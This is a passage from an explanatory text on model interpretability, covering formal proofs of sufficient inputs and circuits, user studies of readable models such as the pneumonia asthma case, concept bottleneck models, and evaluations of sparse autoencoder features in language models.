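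Restricting the proof to realistic inputs would shorten the explanation, but the explanation would then partly describe the patients rather than the model, as with observational Shapley values. Someone also has to specify which inputs are realistic. If only the 400 records in the kidney file count, any value that only one patient has is sufficient for that patient's prediction, because no other record matches it. A patient's unique blood urea value would then count as an explanation of the diagnosis even if the model ignored blood urea.

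Wu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to allow every possible input, so they limit how much each pixel can change. The explanation then depends on the limit. For one image of a "0", the empty set was sufficient when pixels could change by at most 1%, meaning that no pixel had to be held fixed. Larger limits required more pixels. A set of 180 pixels found with a 5% limit is therefore guaranteed to be sufficient only when no other pixel changes by more than 5%, which is a much weaker guarantee than sufficiency under any change. The limit also doesn't make the altered images realistic, since it still allows any pattern of faint noise.

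A another weaker requirement is that the output *usually* stays the same. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, looks for inputs that preserve the output in a large share of random samples. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested its explanations for 100 images per dataset, only 25% of those for digits, 17% for road signs and 3% for colour photographs were strictly sufficient. Anchors never promised that the output would stay the same in every case, but these results show how often its explanations can pass a sampling test without being strictly sufficient. Calculating the exact share of cases in which the output stays the same is #P-complete even for linear classifiers, so these weaker guarantees usually rest on sampling, which can miss rare exceptions.

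A guarantee can also be correct but uninformative. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who queries a hidden linear classifier to find out whether it uses a particular input, such as a postcode. With each prediction, the auditor receives a region around the case in which the prediction never changes. In the worst case, the region contains only rescaled copies of the case. A linear classifier with no constant term always gives these copies the same prediction, so the auditor learns nothing new from the region. In experiments, typical regions did reduce the number of queries. If the auditor instead receives the nearest counterexample, one query is enough, because the counterexample differs from the case only in the inputs that the classifier uses.

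### Proofs about circuits

Sufficient sets are behaviourally faithful within the allowed changes, but they don't show how the model computes its output. The formula (a OR c) AND (b OR c) always returns the same output as (a AND b) OR c, so it has the same sufficient sets, even though its intermediate steps differ. The set {c} is also sufficient in a model that ignores a and b.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a similar guarantee for circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal parts that researchers think produce a given behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the activations of all other parts with fixed values, such as zero. The circuit passes if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a region around the chosen examples. To prove this, they place the network and a copy of the circuit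 side by side, give both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

They compared these circuits with ones found by the usual approach, which checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. The circuits' parts were single units for the digit task and image filters for the other tasks.

| Task | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Parts in proven circuit | Time to find a proven circuit |
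|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Colour photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Road signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but finding them took thousands of times as long; sampling took less than a second. A second test kept the examples fixed and let the activations outside the circuit take any value they could have for inputs in the region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with fixed replacement values passed. All the networks tested were small vision networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Claims about circuits in language models therefore rest on tests with sampled prompts.

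This kind of proof can also cover internal units, which are learned features. It has the same problem with uniqueness. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six internal parts. The output is the XOR of the six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | 0 |

The values of parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do those of 4 and 5, so the network always outputs x₂. Part 1 alone is a circuit that reproduces this output exactly. Parts 2 and 4 together are another, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂. Parts 1, 2 and 3 also form a circuit that fails if any one part is removed, even though removing 2 and 3 together leaves the output unchanged. For circuits, a single pass of the deletion procedure therefore doesn't always give a minimal result, although Hadad and colleagues prove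 that it does under certain conditions on the replacement values.

The circuits {1} and {2, 4} both match the network on every possible input, and neither contains a smaller circuit that does. Circuit {1} copies x₂ directly, while {2, 4} recovers it from two values that both depend on x₁, so even a complete proof that a circuit matches the network doesn't identify a unique mechanism.

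## Whether people can check a model with named inputs

Most people who use a model will never run a verifier on it. If they check it at all, they read it, and named inputs are supposed to make that possible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

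### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. For each apartment they saw eight original inputs: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. They also received a prediction from a linear model. Some had a model that used only two of the inputs:

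price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants had a model that kept these three numbers and added weights for the remaining six inputs. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. The two models were almost equally accurate, and after rounding to the nearest $100,000 they gave the same prediction for every ordinary apartment in the test. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the team presented the model.

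The first experiment had 1,250 participants, split about evenly among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Showing people the model's weights helped them predict its output only when there were two weights. Participants who saw two had a smaller average error than everyone else. For an apartment of 925 square feet with one bathroom, they could add $925,000 for the area and $350,000 for the bathroom, then subtract a fixed $260,000 to get $1,015,000. Participants who saw eight weights did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

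Seeing the weights did not lead people to follow the model more closely when doing so would have helped. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw two weights strayed about as far from the model's predictions as people who had the eight-input model and saw no weights. Participants with a model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

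The last two apartments tested whether people notice a serious mistake. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input model prices it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights had enough information to spot the mistake, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than the estimates of those who didn't. The other was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that the two-input model overpriced by $541,000. Participants who saw the weights made larger errors about its sale price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction.

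Three further experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
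| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants read a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with visible weights if there was no warning, no significant difference if there was |

The third experiment also used another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the participant adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. Again, the values did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people who had eight inputs and no weights.

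Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights made mistakes harder to correct. One is that people were influenced by their guess of the model's prediction, which they could see while giving their own estimate in the first two experiments. Those who knew the weights had guessed accurately, so the price they saw was far too high. Those who didn't know the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guess was wrong about the model but led them to a better estimate. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, so this can't be the whole explanation.

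The other suggestion is information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights don't notice that the apartment is strange. The effect of the warning fits this, as does the third experiment, in which people looked at each apartment before they saw any weights. But "overload" seems a strong word for two weights and a constant. The results support the narrower claim that focusing on the formula can draw people's attention away from the case.

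The participants were laypeople, and the experiments covered one kind of model and one kind of decision. Every group had a model built on original inputs, so we can't tell from the experiments whether principal components would have been worse. They do show that people can use a checkable model and still fail to catch its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did use the weights to find the fault. They read their own model, saw that it would add too much to the price for extra bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. However, they were looking for a weakness and did not have to estimate a price.

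### A curve for each input

The best-known case of someone finding a fault by reading a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Another method learned readable rules, and on one dataset it produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

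The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home patients who needed hospital care to survive.

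Clinicians needed knowledge from outside the data to recognize the problem, since none of the 46 inputs in the later study records intensive care. The rule also had to be about something on which they already had a view. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma field. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could change that weight by hand.

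Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people could still read. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, and their version adds some pairs of inputs:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the curve for input j, which can have any shape the data support, β₀ is a constant, and each fᵢⱼ is a map of how two inputs act together. The age curve, for example, is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds at least a full point. For a patient whose other terms add up to zero, one point raises the probability of death from about 10% to about 23%.

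The training procedure first fits the curves, then looks for pairs of inputs that help explain what the curves miss. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms. At least on these data, readability did not reduce accuracy. After training on 9,847 patients, the model had an ROC area of 0.858 on another 4,352, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

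This model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Anyone reading the asthma term can see this and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. Redrawing the asthma term takes judgement, because there are no data on what happens to asthmatic patients who go without intensive care, and collecting them would be unethical. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, but recommend investigating further before anyone edits those terms.

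A model like this consists entirely of its curves, so an explanation that shows all of them is faithful both behaviourally and mechanistically. A faithful explanation doesn't make the model right for every purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under existing care. The model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

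To understand an input's effect, a reader also has to look at every term that involves it. Risk generally rises with age, but the map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, which the age curve alone doesn't show. Nor can a reader tell from a curve why it has its shape. The age curve jumps at 67, which may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or just chance in the sample.

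### Asthma inside a blend

Caruana and colleagues contrast their model with neural networks, not with blended inputs, but a small example shows why a blend would have been harder to question. Let a stand for asthma and w for wheezing, both rescaled, and suppose that a model adds −0.2a + 0.6w to the log odds of death. (These weights are invented.) Using the sum and difference from the two-input example, p = (a + w)/√2 and q = (a − w)/√2, the same model adds

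0.28p − 0.57q

A doctor would readily accept that p, a general measure of breathing trouble, raises the risk. The negative weight on q should alarm the doctor, but q is the amount by which asthma exceeds wheezing on a rescaled measure, and a doctor wouldn't know from clinical experience whether its weight should be positive or negative.

The effect of asthma can still be recovered, because (0.28 − 0.57)/√2 is about −0.2, but someone has to think of calculating it. A forest of trees trained on 27 components has no single number for the effect, so a tester would have to change the asthma field in many records and observe the predictions.

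The blend is also harder to repair. Deleting the q term leaves 0.2a + 0.2w, which corrects the sign for asthma but cuts the effect of wheezing by two-thirds. With named inputs, an editor can change the asthma term without changing the wheezing term.

The pneumonia project is a case history, and nobody measured how many doctors would have noticed the asthma rule or how many harmless patterns they would have "repaired" by mistake. Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmission, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They sorted the terms by their contribution to one patient's risk and read only the first six. For a patient with a 93% predicted risk, four of the six counted earlier hospital stays. This usefully explains one prediction, but a fault like the asthma rule could be among the thousands of terms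 that nobody reads.

### Named inputs that are hard to read

People can misread an input's value even when they recognize its name. In the pneumonia data, heart rate is 0 for 91% of patients. The zero means that nobody measured it or that someone assumed it was normal, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, uses the same code, and the model lowers the predicted risk for patients with a value of 0. A doctor who compared the explanation with the patient's record would find that they agree, but could still misunderstand what the 0 means.

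Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, based on experience with deployed systems, that a model is only as interpretable as its features. Even a regression can be impossible to understand if people can't understand its inputs. They call for more attention to whether the people who act on a prediction can use the features in its explanation.

A field that stores a diagnosis as a number from 1 to 6 is an original input, but it's meaningless without the codebook. A pixel in an image of a handwritten digit has an exact position and brightness, but nobody can say how bright it should be in a 7. The number of hospital stays in the past year is a plain count, which is neither an original input nor a learned feature, but a patient can confirm it from memory.

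The apartment model overpriced the three-bathroom apartment because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Displaying "bathrooms per bedroom: 3" might have had the same effect as the warning in the fourth experiment, but nobody tested this.

Zytek and colleagues also argue that converting data back into a readable form matters as much as preparing it for the model. In the kidney study, this would mean reporting the specific gravity of urine as one field in its own unit, instead of as five columns of zeros and ones.

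European law requires an explanation that the person affected can use. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how. The Court suggests it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Someone could test that claim against the system's behaviour. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A customer told only "Your credit score is 590" would not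 know which data the company used or how different data would have changed the result.

### Checking learned concepts

Some learned features have names that people understand. A concept bottleneck model, for example, learns to detect a few named concepts in its input, then predicts from those concepts alone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues tested two such models with 705 participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). One model classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent using six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other told two species of sparrow apart using six visual concepts, such as "striped chest".

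In the email study, 363 participants each classified ten emails, of which the model classified eight correctly. Participants without a model were 76% accurate, and those who saw only the model's answer were 81% accurate. Those who also saw the model's concepts were 83% accurate, as were those who could switch the concepts on and off and watch the answer change. The differences among the three groups with a model were not significant.

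The concepts did help participants on emails the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts but could not change them were 68% accurate on these emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the difference is in the opposite direction to the apartment result.

The two tasks may differ in where the mistake was visible. The apartment data were correct, but the model weighted them wrongly. In the email task, a concept could itself be wrong, and participants could check it by reading the email. If the model detects time pressure in an email that sets no deadline, the reader has a reason to doubt its answer. The participants who could change concepts did so mainly when the model had detected them incorrectly. Across both studies, however, Bogani and colleagues found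 that concepts improved accuracy only when people considered the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively used the controls.

Other recent studies give less reason for confidence. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants did not seem to care whether a concept-based explanation suggested that an image model had used the background in its decision. A model that relies on the background may fail when the background changes, so a checker ought to notice this. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that people changed a model's concepts less over time. They still intervened more when the concepts were wrong, which suggests that they were learning how the model behaved and not just losing interest. But they reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

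*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) comes closer to forward simulation. Its concepts are logical descriptions of the questions that a question-answering system gets right or wrong. Participants read a plain-language version of a description, along with facts about a question, and judged whether the system could answer it. The majority was correct for 16 of 20 questions, whereas guessing would give about ten. This probably makes the explanations look better than they are, because the researchers used only questions that the descriptions classified correctly. Some of the errors arose because ChatGPT did not always translate the logical descriptions into plain language accurately.

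No study seems to have compared the two kinds of explanation directly, by showing one group the original inputs and another group learned features for the same model. The apartment model would suit such a test because its eight inputs can be converted into eight principal components without losing information. One group could see weights on bathrooms and square feet and the other weights on the components, while both saw the same predicted prices.

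## Sparse autoencoder features tested against random ones

Researchers choose the concepts in a bottleneck model before training it. An ordinary language model has no predefined concepts, so researchers who want to explain it through learned features have to find the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then name them.

### From neurons to a dictionary

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to label. The most common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction across many neurons. A space of 2,304 dimensions can fit only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Features stored this way interfere slightly, but this does little harm if few are active at once.

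A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. Let x be the activations at one point in the model. An encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each of m features, and a decoder adds up the features' directions dⱼ in those proportions:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m + a constant

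The function f sets most strengths to zero. Together the directions form a dictionary, which typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as x has dimensions. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty that the lasso also uses. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each input, BatchTopK spreads a budget over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

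This objective does not measure meaning, and its penalty can favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "animal" as direction a and "dog" as direction d, where a and d are perpendicular unit vectors. A text about a cat produces the activation a, and a text about a dog produces a + d. With a dictionary containing a and d, the dog text activates two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a dictionary containing a and (a + d)/√2, it activates only one feature, of strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The two dictionaries reconstruct both texts equally well, so training favours the second, whose "animal" feature does not activate on the dog text.

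Researchers call this absorption. A person who checks the "animal" feature by reading the texts that activate it will find cats and horses but no sign that dogs are missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

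### How a feature gets its label

A trained dictionary contains numbered directions, which another language model usually labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked for a label describing what they had in common. A second copy of the model then received the label and 100 new texts, 50 of which activated the feature, and had to guess which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance.

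This is forward simulation applied to one feature, and it makes the label possible to check. But a high score on a balanced test can make a label look more accurate than it is. Suppose that a label gives the right answer for 90% of activating texts and 90% of the others, and that the feature activates on one text in 100. Out of 10,000 ordinary texts, the label would fit 90 that activate the feature and 990 that don't, so more than nine in ten of the texts that fit the label would not activate the feature.

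The score also measures only the link between texts and the feature's activation, not whether the language model uses the feature.

### Known features in synthetic data

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and a target of 20 active features. These settings matched the way the data was made, whereas the correct settings for a real language model are unknown.

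The experiment measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average. It measured recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest one in the dictionary using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Frequencies of the true features | Explained variance | Features recovered by TopK | Features recovered by the other three designs |
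|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | About 0.67 for the other three | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Widely varying | About 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, only 3 of the 3,200 had a match above 0.8 in the BatchTopK dictionary, although that dictionary explained two-thirds of the variance. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the data well without containing the features that produced it.

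The second row is closer to real text, where a few features are common and most are rare. The dictionaries recovered the most frequent features and missed the rest. Under the formula that generated the data, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%, so learning the others would improve an autoencoder's reconstruction very little. But the rare features may be the ones that matter to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

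TopK's near-perfect result also depends on setting k to match the number of active features, which is unknown in a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with 128 true features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50.

The synthetic features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the features harder to recover. On a newer benchmark with correlated features, TopK autoencoders again came closest to the true directions.

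### Trained dictionaries against partly random ones

For a real language model, researchers have judged dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high a dictionary can score if it learns only part of what it is supposed to learn. Using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 features and three handicapped versions:

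- In the first, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values.
- In the second, they can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the third, the encoder's weights stay fixed at random values, so only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The first test was the label score. The second was sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. The third was causal editing. For a statement like "Paris is in France", the team replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and ran the rest of the model. A good edit makes the model output Japan as Paris's country but still output French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other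 facts alone.

The paper's summary gives the handicapped versions 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the handicapped scores do not all come from the same version. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs, are less uniform.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
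|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No handicapped version matches the trained dictionary on every test, so the paper's word "match" is too strong. The version with fixed directions nearly matches it on probing with one feature but does much worse on editing. The version kept near random directions matches it on editing and on labels (0.88 in the main results, from a single run), but falls well behind on probing with five features. Korznikov and colleagues made 60 comparisons on single-feature probing and editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, and the trained dictionary was significantly better in 41.

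An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail at every intended change and leave every other fact alone. Relative to that baseline, the fixed random directions achieve very little at layer 12. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are weak evidence about both trained and random features.

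The second handicapped version keeps its directions near their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given true feature lying within reach of one of these directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but this version can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the single-feature probing score to 0.637. These drops are smaller than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the right directions.

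Single-feature probing is vulnerable for the simpler reason that it uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 features, and some will track a concept by luck. Breast-cancer researchers had the same problem with thousands of genes, and Venet and colleagues addressed it the same way, by comparing published gene lists with random ones.

A good score on labels, probing or editing doesn't show that a dictionary has found the features the model uses, since dictionaries that cannot contain those features score nearly as well. A trained dictionary could still contain many real features and score only slightly higher, because the tests also reward other things. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design report the gap between it and the handicapped versions.

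### Detecting concepts with and without the dictionary

If sparse autoencoders isolate concepts, their features should help detect those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. Some probes received the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose values differed most between the two classes. Others received the raw activations and used five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

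The team selected one probe per task using validation data, then compared test results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Choosing the best probe of each kind on the test data would have favoured whichever kind had more attempts. With plenty of balanced data, the team's procedure selected an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average performance.

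Autoencoder features did not improve average performance when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. They had a better chance of helping when data were poor, since a short list of meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activations. The team also flipped some of the training labels and compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations, and again found no gain. On eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, the autoencoder probes often did worse.

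The labels did help to explain one of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another about materials in scientific experiments. The team had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels sounded, then kept only the top one, which raised the area under the ROC curve on the shifted texts by 0.024. A probe on raw activations can't be pruned this way because it has no labelled features.

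The comparison with raw activations measures whether the features are useful. A feature could be a real part of the model's computation and still add nothing to a probe that already has all the activations. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with random dictionaries comes closer to testing whether the features are real, and the two results are compatible.

### When training is repeated

A training run starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If the dictionary recovers features that exist in the model, a second run with another seed should find most of them again. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose as evidence that autoencoders are sensitive to their starting point. The paper reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

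Researchers measure the share of features that recur in two dictionaries by matching each feature in one with the most similar feature in the other, then counting the pairs whose similarity is above a cut-off. The share depends on the cut-off and on the dictionaries' design and size, so a result from one comparison may not hold for another.

The dog example shows how the disagreement can arise. Suppose the autoencoder can use two features per text and its objective doesn't penalize their strength, as in TopK. Then the dictionary with a and d and the one with a and (a + d)/√2 both reconstruct every text perfectly. They score equally on the objective, so the random seed can determine which one is learned. The "dog" features from the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a cut-off of 0.8 would count them as different even though both respond to dogs.

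A dictionary can score well even if its features do not recur in other dictionaries. If the features in two dictionaries must each keep a similarity of 0.95 with their own random starting directions, geometry prevents any feature in one from reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any feature in the other. Dictionaries under this limit still scored 0.681 on editing, compared with 0.720 for a fully trained one.

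Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can recur across runs without being meaningful. The sparsity penalty could produce the absorbed "animal" feature in every run, much as the lasso repeated the same errors in Zheng and Raskutti's simulations.

The seed is a practical obstacle to checking an explanation. Two laboratories that both select serum creatinine are referring to the same measurement, but if both report a feature labelled "deception", they may have found different directions, and comparing the labels won't show this.

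### Filtering features with knockoffs

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with a synthetic copy of itself. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews using 4,096 labelled sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the dictionary's 32,768. The method selected 129 of these, with a target of at most 10% false selections on average.

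This limits the number of features that correlate with sentiment only by chance. The paper also claims that the other 75% of the candidates are noise or spurious. Knockoffs can't support that claim, because they often leave out both members of a near-duplicate pair, and feature splitting can spread one concept over several overlapping features.

Enkhbayar also generated the copies from a normal distribution, but a sparse feature is zero for many inputs, so the copies may not resemble the real features closely enough for the guarantee to hold. The initial selection by average activation favours common features, which the synthetic test suggests are easier to find.

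Even a perfect filter of this kind would show only that a feature carries information about a review's label, not that the language model uses the feature.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature with the highest statistical association score for this type of question barely changed that probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

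A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it, which is also why observational Shapley values can credit an input the model ignores. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output copies the second. A probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but raising only the first would not change the output.

Guo and colleagues use the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation moves slightly. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations, the predicted effect is

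average over prompts of (Δ · gradient of the output)

They compared these predictions with actual interventions in four language models. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss partly because predictions of no effect counted as wrong. They read only the last word's activations, so they predicted no effect for features that act earlier in the prompt.

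The gradient describes the effect of small changes. When the team pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most of the gradient's predictions were off by more than half the actual effect. The only reliable way to measure the effect of a large intervention is to run it.

Interventions can mislead too. Replacing activations with an edited reconstruction changes them in two ways, through the edit and through the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back, so that only the edit remains:

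new activation = old activation + (change in feature strengths, each times its direction)

Makelov and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer as intended, but through a route the model had not been using. The explanation that the edit seemed to support was therefore wrong.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran interventions in a toy network with known features. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of the features. Bal matched each of the 22 to the closest dictionary direction, ignoring sign, and counted a feature as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, two of the 22 matched directions never activated when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

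Some of these failures occur because the network can save space by storing two features as opposite directions along one line. A dictionary entry pointing along that line matches both almost perfectly if one ignores the sign, but it activates only for the feature on its positive side. Monitoring the entry would therefore miss the other feature, although pushing the activations backwards along the line would still produce it. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal found matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven failed in this way. Seven matches are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

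### Certifying the reconstruction

The proofs about sufficient sets and circuits covered small networks. For large language models, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a statistical guarantee with a narrower aim. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how well it predicts the next word. With enough test data, their bound is

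loss of the original model ≤ loss with the reconstruction + average gap between the two + a correction for unfamiliar features

The correction covers inputs that need features missing from an earlier calibration set. The layer gets a certificate if the total is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all words.

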